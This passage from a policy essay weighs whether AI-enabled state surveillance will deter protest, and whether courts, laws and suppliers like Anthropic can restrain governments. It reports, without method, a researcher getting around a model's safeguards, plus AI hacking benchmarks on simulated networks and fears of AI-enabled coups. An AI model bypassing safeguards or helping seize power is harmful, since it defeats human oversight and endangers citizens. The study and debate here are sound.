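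When the prompts mentioned data collection, people's comfort with sharing their opinions online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information fell by 13 per cent, and the odds that they would disclose something personal fell by 23 per cent. These are small changes. If 80 per cent of people would normally feel comfortable searching, a 13 per cent fall in the odds would reduce that to about 78 per cent.

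The effects were small partly because the prompts barely changed how closely people thought they were being watched. The average rating was 3.69 out of 5 when data collection wasn't mentioned and 3.77 when it was. The experiment therefore measured how an extra reminder affects people who already expect surveillance, not how freely they would speak if they expected none. In an earlier survey, between 20 and 45 per cent of Swiss internet users said they had held back in various online activities because of data collection. These figures may be closer to the total effect, though people may misjudge why they stayed silent.

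There is little sign that the effect builds up with repeated prompts. People who happened to receive more prompts about data collection were less comfortable searching, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. Other experiments have found no effect. Teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection, for instance, did not change their behaviour.

None of these studies tests police surveillance at a protest. When British police planned to use live facial recognition at protests in May 2026, Big Brother Watch's *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026) predicted that this would deter many people from expressing their views. The prediction is not a measurement, but it is plausible because a camera that can identify a protester is more threatening than an article about phone apps.

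### Self-censorship under authoritarian rule

Reminders of surveillance also have a modest average effect in authoritarian states, where citizens have more to fear. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after the authorities had killed hundreds during mass protests. Reading that the government might be able to see what they did online made participants 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions about politics. Telling people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference.

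The reminder reduced answers by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, but by only 0.9 points among those who did not. Karpa suggests that this is because better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous. They are also best able to tell others what the state media leave out, so their silence may matter more than other people's.

Small changes in individual fear can have a larger effect on protests, because people consider what others will do. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu asked 539 students at two Chinese universities to imagine that their university had moved them into worse housing and refused a refund. In this scenario, they could join a petition to the education ministry, at the risk of interrogation and a mark on their record. Some students then read that the university was monitoring students digitally, others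 that it was using student informers, and others that it did not know who was taking part.

On average, students expected 43.7 per cent of their hall to join. Digital surveillance lowered this estimate by 15.8 percentage points, and informers lowered it by 17.9. Digital surveillance also made students less willing to join themselves, mainly because they expected fewer others to join. This makes the horizontal information problem worse, because even someone who is not afraid may stay at home if everyone else seems afraid.

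Informers damaged the students' goodwill much more than digital surveillance did. Informers lowered trust in other students by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while digital surveillance lowered it by 0.6. Informers also lowered approval of the university by 1.4 points, while digital surveillance had no clear effect on it. If this holds outside a university, a ruler who replaces informers with software could deter as many protests and cause less resentment. However, the description of informers emphasised betrayal and personal gain, which may explain part of the difference.

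### Whether control still needs people

Beraja and colleagues found that a year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the best evidence that AI replaces security staff, and it counts against the view that control always takes as much labour as before.

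It does not show that police can manage without people. A force that hires fewer officers may still be growing, and a department may hire fewer because it has spent the money on AI. The shift towards desk work suggests that people still had to interpret what the software found. Language models can now do much of that work, so the desk jobs that facial recognition created may be easier to automate than the patrols it replaced.

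Police figures also leave out much of the relevant workforce. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) describes neighbourhood agents in China who wear red armbands or vests, visit people on watch lists and settle complaints. Local governments recruit these agents, but they are not formal government employees. A city could therefore hire fewer police officers while recruiting more agents.

Guo found that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where there were more of these agents, but not where there were more cameras. Agents promise attention to some residents and threaten others. Many neighbourhoods score agents out of ten each month, deducting one point for neglecting patrol records but up to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Guo's comparison is weaker evidence against the effectiveness of facial recognition, because Beraja and colleagues also found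 that cameras achieve little without AI.

Technology can also make the agents work harder. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, on 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts. Many cities make grid workers, who monitor households and mediate disputes, carry phones that track their movements. The workers must also upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell significantly in cities that adopted this kind of monitoring.

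Pei is right that Chinese surveillance depends on people, because monitoring the workers would achieve nothing if their work were unimportant. But the police hiring result suggests that the state needs fewer officers for each task, and Zhang's result suggests that it relies less on the goodwill of those who remain. Workers can be essential and still have less power than before to obstruct the ruler. For example, a grid worker can resist in a small way by inventing his patrol reports, but this is harder when his phone tracks him.

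### What a quiet street can hide

Opposition can persist even when protests decline. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Austrian Institute for International Affairs, 2026) describes how governments use facial recognition and online monitoring to make public protest riskier for individuals. People may respond by choosing forms of dissent that are harder to see. If researchers count only public events, surveillance will then appear to have reduced dissent. In a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, summarised by Festic and colleagues, a new national security law did not directly reduce political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but they responded by protecting their privacy and became more politically active.

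Kuran's threshold model shows how calm can mislead a ruler. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before they join. Ten people, one at each threshold from zero to nine, would all end up protesting. Suppose surveillance frightens each of them into wanting one more companion, without changing their opinion of the government. Their thresholds now run from one to ten, so nobody goes first and there is no protest. But if one outsider starts protesting, the person with a threshold of one joins, then the next, until all ten are protesting.

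A ruler's best protection against a challenger from outside the regime is to arrest him before anyone joins him. Facial recognition makes that easier, but it does not always prevent protests, such as those against China's lockdowns in 2022.

Almost all the evidence on protests comes from China, which had a large police force and a party organisation before it had AI. The same software might reduce protests less in a country with few officers to act on an alert. Most of the data also predate AI agents, which can act on what they find, so today's effect could be considerably larger than the one Beraja and colleagues measured, unless protesters have adapted just as quickly.

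A study could settle the matter by tracking both protests and private opinion for several years in several countries where police adopted AI agents at different times. It would need a safe way for people to criticise the government, such as a list experiment, in which people say how many statements they agree with but not which ones. Only half of them receive a list that includes the sensitive statement, so the difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the share of people who agree with it. Amodei's fear would be justified if protests stayed rare for years while private discontent remained high. If protests returned as people got used to the agents, surveillance would only have delayed them.

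## Whether laws, courts and suppliers restrain it

Patel thinks that once AI makes mass surveillance cheap, little except political expectation will keep the American government from adopting it. Others think courts, legislatures and the press will restrain the government more than Patel expects. If they are right, the evidence of restraint should be strongest in the United States and Europe, where judges often rule against governments and officials usually comply.

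The evidence is mixed. American courts have limited how police obtain location records, and a Texas officer is in prison for misusing a camera network. But agencies can buy much of the data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and the European Union's AI law does not cover national security work. When an AI company refused to lift two limits on how the US military could use its model, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

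### Records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search a home, and a judge must first find probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Records held by a company have had much less protection since the 1970s, when the Supreme Court ruled that people had no constitutional claim to privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dialled. Under this third-party doctrine, someone who voluntarily gives information to a company accepts the risk that the company will pass it on. Police can often get such records with a subpoena, which requires less evidence than a warrant and may not involve a judge.

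*Carpenter* made an exception in 2018 for location histories held by phone companies. The U.S. Supreme Court's latest ruling on location data, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), extends that exception. The case began with a robbery at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which starts from a place instead of a person. The warrant required Google to provide anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google found 19 users, according to Jacobs's *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*. Police narrowed the list, and Google then named three people, including Okello Chatrie.

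The government argued that police had not conducted a search, because they looked at only a short period and Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. The court rejected both arguments on 29 June 2026. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres, on average 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the much less precise records in *Carpenter*. The court also doubted that people really choose to share this information, since they can hardly do without a phone and Google had repeatedly prompted them to turn the feature on.

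Six justices sided with Chatrie, but only five accepted this reasoning. According to Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026), Neil Gorsuch would have treated the location history as Chatrie's property, like a diary. The court did not decide whether the warrant was valid (Fritze, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, 2026). Chatrie's lawyers had warned that police could draw a geofence around a church or a political rally and find out who was there. How far the ruling prevents this depends on how broad a warrant the lower courts allow.

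A change in Google's systems may restrict geofence searches more than the ruling does. The company has started storing more location data on users' phones instead of its servers, so it cannot hand that data over. But many other apps collect locations and share them with third parties.

### Buying data and joining databases

Data brokers compile records from apps, advertisers and other businesses and sell them to customers, including government agencies. The agencies argue that buying a product is not a search. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data it had bought. In 2023 the Director of National Intelligence declassified a report acknowledging that commercial data covered nearly everyone and included details agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all.

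*Chatrie* does not settle whether agencies may keep buying location data, because the case concerned data that police had demanded. Its reasoning helps opponents of the purchases, since the court held that people keep a privacy interest in their location even when a company has the records. The government can reply that any paying customer could learn the same things from a broker. For now, an agency that needs a warrant to get someone's movements from Google may be able to buy similar records elsewhere. The purchases are also hard to challenge, because people seldom find out that an agency has bought their data.

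Federal agencies already hold a great deal of information, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how they share it. The act has wide exceptions, including one for any announced "routine use" that is compatible with the agency's reason for collecting the data. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records, with the stated aim of finding waste and fraud. The Department of Homeland Security then expanded SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, so officials could search it by Social Security number and check many people at once.

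The tax service also agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they wanted to deport. One federal judge declined to stop this in May 2025. Another halted it in November, but by then the tax service had supplied about 47,000 addresses in response to a request covering 1.28 million people. AI makes such delays more harmful, because software can search and copy a combined database long before a court decides the case.

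### Police misuse of licence-plate cameras

Police can search people's movements through licence-plate camera networks without a warrant, and many places do not require them to link a search to an investigation, Jacobs notes in *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras*. The largest American supplier, Flock Safety, has more than 80,000 cameras, which log billions of plates a month, according to Mother Jones' *Police keep losing their jobs for using Flock cameras to stalk people* (2026). Officers can look up a plate or receive an alert when a car passes a camera.

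Josue Ayala, a Milwaukee police officer, used Flock cameras to search for his partner's license plate 124 times and her former partner's 55 times. He gave "investigation" as the reason for every search. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026) reports that one of the two people he tracked discovered the searches on a website that published Flock's audit logs, which record who searched for what. Ayala resigned and received a year's probation. Prosecutors later charged the officer who had investigated him with the same kind of misuse.

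In the worst known case, Zachary Klein, an officer in Lufkin, Texas, tracked his former girlfriend, her relatives and men she had dated. USA Today's *Prolific Flock misuser sent to prison* reports that he ran more than 25,000 improper searches from July 2024, or over 30 a day. He pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts, and on 30 September 2026 a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

A *Washington Post* review that Jacobs summarises found at least 50 officers accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, 46 of them in cases involving Flock. Flock replies that misuse is a small fraction of all searches, which is probably true, but nobody can calculate the fraction because departments typically check the logs only after someone complains. The company has built software that looks for suspicious patterns and says all police customers will have to use it by the end of 2026. It has also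 started removing identifying details from the logs it shares, so Ayala's victims could not catch him in the same way today.

Prosecutors, reporters and employers have clearly restrained some individual officers. They do much less to restrain searches that a police department approves of. Mother Jones reports that police have used license plate readers to pursue immigrants without warrants and to track people who cross state lines for abortions. Even a perfect audit log would record those searches as legitimate if the department considered them so.

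Voters and local politicians can restrict the network itself. At least 30 municipalities cancelled their Flock contracts in 2025, and the governor of Texas has since barred local police from spending state money on the cameras. But Flock says it operates in more than 6,000 communities, so 30 cancellations are about 0.5 per cent of them. Jacobs quotes the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, who says *Chatrie* "plants the seeds" for arguments that other kinds of mass surveillance, such as city camera networks, might also require a warrant. If courts agree, an officer like Klein would have to get a judge's approval before each search.

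### Europe's limits on live facial recognition

The European Union regulates the use of surveillance more directly. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use these tools to search for particular missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find a suspect in a serious crime listed in the Act.

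Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing the practice. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the data.

These rules would prevent much of what British police do. London's Metropolitan Police, for example, scans crowds under general policing and data protection law instead of a statute written for the purpose. A British watchlist can include people wanted for shoplifting, which is not on the EU's list of serious crimes.

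The Act is much more lenient about searching recorded video than about live identification. Police who film a march and identify the marchers the next day are not using live identification, although the effect on the marchers may be similar. Rules for such searches were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and negotiators for the EU's parliament and governments later agreed on December 2027.

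Hungary tested these limits in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify participants. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act, since attending a march is not a serious crime. Tens of thousands still marched in Budapest that June, and police later said they would not punish them. The size of the crowd may have protected the marchers at least as much as the Act did.

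### Intelligence agencies

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain, which is outside the EU, makes similar exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which the campaign group Privacy International published on 3 November 2026, concludes that British intelligence agencies are exempt from many of the rules that govern AI elsewhere in government and use AI "with few guardrails or consequences".

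The group believes that the agencies use AI to analyze large amounts of public and private data. Likely uses include mapping people's relationships, predicting their movements, judging the mood of what they write and choosing intelligence targets. Because the agencies work in secret, the group inferred this from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. These sources show that the agencies are investing in AI, but reveal much less about how many people they watch with it.

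British agencies need warrants for many kinds of interception, and an independent judicial commissioner has to approve them, so "few guardrails" may be too strong. These controls mostly govern which data an agency may obtain and examine. They place fewer limits on what software may then infer from the data, which AI has made easier. In 2024 Parliament also relaxed the rules for large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. An agency could combine several such datasets and learn things that none of them contains.

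Secrecy weakens every restraint described so far, because people cannot sue over a search they do not know about and reporters cannot publish a log they never see. An AI company that supplies an agency may therefore be one of the few outsiders able to object.

### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the clearest test of whether a supplier can restrain a government. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the dispute's history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

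American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for purposes including offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on domestic surveillance and on AI control of lethal weapons. Amodei said that AI made possible forms of domestic surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also considered Claude too unreliable to control lethal weapons. Both limits were only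 written terms, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or switch off a model it had delivered.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not add its own limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The value of that assurance depends on what "mass surveillance" means. Buying millions of location records from a broker and having AI analyse them might well count as a lawful use.

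At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government can't do without it.

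Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the only analysis supporting the designations, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here".

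### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress required challenges under one of those laws to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures before her were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government, which the First Amendment protects. She also found that the government had blacklisted Anthropic without giving it a chance to respond. The Pentagon had suggested that the company might sabotage or disable Claude during a military operation, but produced no evidence that Anthropic could do so. According to Mondaq, the government conceded that Hegseth had no power to bar contractors from all commercial dealings with the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose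 another supplier, but objected to the government punishing Anthropic as well.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The result depended largely on the word "manipulate", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

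| | Law before Judge Lin (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law before the D.C. Circuit (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No, according to the majority |
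| Outcome | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, however good the reasons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Both rulings can stand because a company can manipulate its own product without being an adversary. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

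The two courts' findings on the Pentagon's motives are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, whereas the majority found that it had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, which are better evidence of retaliation than a formal notice. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, so it is hard to believe he had a different motive for each.

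The courts also emphasised different technical facts. Lin relied on the fact that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Even if a supplier cannot alter a model it has delivered, it can train the next one to refuse more requests.

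The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the military. The rest of the government may still use it, as may contractors in their other work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The objection is serious because nearly all software companies decide what their products will not do. However, the statute also requires the Pentagon to find that excluding a product is necessary for national security.

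The government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's case on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

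### What rival suppliers agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. A policy he issued in January requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted that standard for classified work.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, but its contracts contain limits that sound very similar to Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as prohibiting mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". In March OpenAI published further wording that rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

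Amodei dismissed the arrangement in an internal memo as "safety theater". The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's limits because they are weaker. For instance, a ban on deliberate tracking might permit a search that collects information about Americans incidentally. Alternatively, the terms may be nearly equivalent and the Pentagon may have objected mainly to Anthropic itself, as Lin's ruling suggests. If OpenAI's limits have the same effect as Anthropic's, then Anthropic's refusal did not open the way to domestic surveillance through its main rival, and the Pentagon has accepted that a supplier may set conditions.

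### Whether a supplier's refusal is a real check

One objection to relying on companies like Anthropic for restraint is that other suppliers will replace them. In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Israel's Unit 8200 had apparently moved its archive of Palestinian calls before Microsoft cut off services to the unit.

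This reply is strong because refusal by suppliers works only if all of them refuse, whereas in the earlier example of a coup, one informer among 100 plotters was enough to stop the plot. If five companies could do the job and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 3 per cent. Open-weight models further reduce the chance that refusal works, because a government can run them without anyone's agreement.

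The companies influence one another's decisions, which could strengthen or weaken suppliers' ability to restrain the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so one company's refusal can encourage resistance inside others. Punishing that company could discourage others from refusing. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But it went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A large company with many other customers can evidently survive refusing the Pentagon, but a small one that depends on military contracts might not.

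A supplier's refusal can still cause delay, particularly when the best model is hard to replace. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and reportedly used it to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. But the delay was a weak restraint, because the military had the model throughout. A contract that Anthropic could not monitor would have restrained the Pentagon only if officials chose to obey it or someone inside reported a breach. A model that refuses by itself would be a firmer check, but the D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to treat such a model as a supply chain risk.

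The other reply is that elected governments should set the limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold critical technology is a danger even if it intends no harm. The D.C. Circuit similarly said that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks. OpenAI partly agrees, describing its role as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone". Nobody elected Amodei, and the power to refuse support for policies that voters fear would also let a company refuse support for policies they want.

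This is a good argument for having Congress write the rules. It is a weaker argument for "all lawful uses" while Congress has left large gaps, because the executive decides what to do in those gaps and interprets the law in secret. Elections also restrain a government less if it can use AI to watch its opponents. Declining to sell something is also different from controlling how the buyer fights. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so he was not trying to keep it dependent on Claude.

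The two replies are also hard to combine. One company's refusal can override an elected government only if no other company will readily do the work, and in that case the refusal is a real check. The Pentagon's quick move to other suppliers suggests that Anthropic had little power to stop domestic surveillance. Its refusal achieved more by making the issue public and prompting OpenAI to publish its own terms.

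An inspector with access to classified records could find out how much these restraints achieve. The inspector would compare how many people's location data agencies demanded after *Chatrie* with how many people's data they bought, and would check whether the Pentagon was using other companies' models for the domestic surveillance that Anthropic's terms had banned. The institutional view would gain support if demands fell without a matching rise in purchases, and if officials had proposed such surveillance but dropped it because of a law or contract. Patel would be right if the agencies had bought the data instead and found a more willing supplier.

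## Whether AI gathers power in a few companies and governments

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that one company or agency could get AI far ahead of everyone else's and use it to take power. Patel expects freely available models to trail the best commercial ones by about a year, which would soon give nearly everyone access to most of what AI can do today. Both could be right, because a few companies own most of the computing power and build the best models, but any given level of capability quickly becomes cheap and easy to obtain. Cheap, widespread AI is enough for surveillance, whereas an advantage in war or hacking depends on having better AI than one's opponents.

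### Who owns the computers and builds the models

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most by Epoch AI's estimate, mainly because it designs its own chips. The data omit some chips, so the companies' true share may be lower.

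Few others could match the spending of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion in the whole year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Split evenly among five companies, the 2026 total would be $154 billion each, though some of this spending is not for AI.

Only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top developers. Some, such as Google, own their computers, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs. The top developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI thinks their share could grow considerably within a few years.

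No developer had a large lead in spring 2026. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe would probably require a much larger lead, or a way to stop other developers from interfering.

Other owners' share of the world's computing power fell from 37 to 29 per cent, but they may still have more computing power than before. If the world total doubled over the same period, they ended up with 57 per cent more. Their share matters if one of them wants to build a rival to the best model, but a police force only needs enough computers to run an existing model.

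### How long a lead lasts

The best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, are now months ahead of the best open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in hacking by testing models on individual tasks and on breaking into simulated company networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The table adds several estimates from Epoch AI's collection of findings, *Open-weight models*.

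| Skill | Source and date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

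These lags are shorter than Patel's year, but they may understate the leading companies' advantage, because developers can use a new model before releasing it. Progress is also uneven. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability jumped in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

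A later test found a fairly small gap between a restricted OpenAI model and an open-weight DeepSeek model. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED article, the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. The OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives and the DeepSeek model 73 per cent. In the harder test, which involved getting from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI.

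### Which kind of power depends on which trend

Much surveillance work, such as summarising messages or describing what a camera sees, does not get harder over time. Suppose the best closed model first does such a job well in January, and open-weight models trail by four months. From May, any government with suitable computers can do the job, and no company can take that ability away. But if that government is competing with a rival that has the best model, it will still be four months behind a year later.

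Concentration among AI companies therefore has little effect on who can carry out today's level of AI surveillance. Mali's intelligence service already runs its dossier system on models stored in the country, and the falling prices that Epoch AI has measured will help other governments do the same. Rulers who already have records, police and prisons will gain the most. If a hundred rulers use the same free model to watch their own citizens, AI could spread power among governments while concentrating it within each country.

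Access to the best model matters more for hacking and for defending against it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies to find flaws in their software. A study summarized by Mediafax compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic had barred. The 13 companies each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month, on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the gain was only about 40 per cent. Anthropic chose the companies, so they may have differed from the others in other ways, but even the smaller gain would be a considerable benefit for one developer to hand out.

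A brief lead in hacking can have lasting effects, since an attacker who breaks into a network in March may still have access in December. Armies take years to buy and deploy weapons, so a few months' lead in software probably matters less to them, unless AI greatly speeds up weapons design and production.

Cheap substitutes limit what a leading developer can charge. AISI found that, on hacking tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. But customers need computers even to run a free model, and many will rent them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Competition could therefore make AI models very cheap while the same few companies still control the computing power.

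### How a government switched off two models

A government can also control AI companies more easily when there are only a few. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

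The order came after Amazon warned that one of its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Officials feared that attackers could use the method for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method also worked on models that had been on sale for months. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials were also worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

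Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls altogether after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be true, but the government obtained concessions before lifting the controls.

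The order took effect quickly because every user depended on computers that Anthropic controlled. No government could withdraw an open-weight model this way, since people around the world would already have copies.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but that this order was arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. After the Pentagon dispute, it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The same uncertainty would help a government punish a company for refusing to support surveillance, because officials could cite national security and keep the details secret.

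Hoefer warns that a series of individual orders can become a general policy without any public debate. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models in October. In *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation*, Henry Farrell traces the problem further back, to the wide discretion that export controls give any president. The Biden administration had proposed using these controls to decide who across the world could have advanced AI. Farrell thinks Anthropic cannot easily object to such power because it has supported using national security tools to keep America ahead.

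### Leverage through chips

The United States can also pressure foreign developers by restricting their access to chips. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to get round limits on importing the chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

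Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the rule could slow the spread of AI in other countries too. Suppose one developer made all the open-weight models, and each matched a four-month-old closed model at release. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from four months to ten between releases, and average seven. With a release every twelve months, it would average ten. Real lags are shorter because several developers release models at different times.

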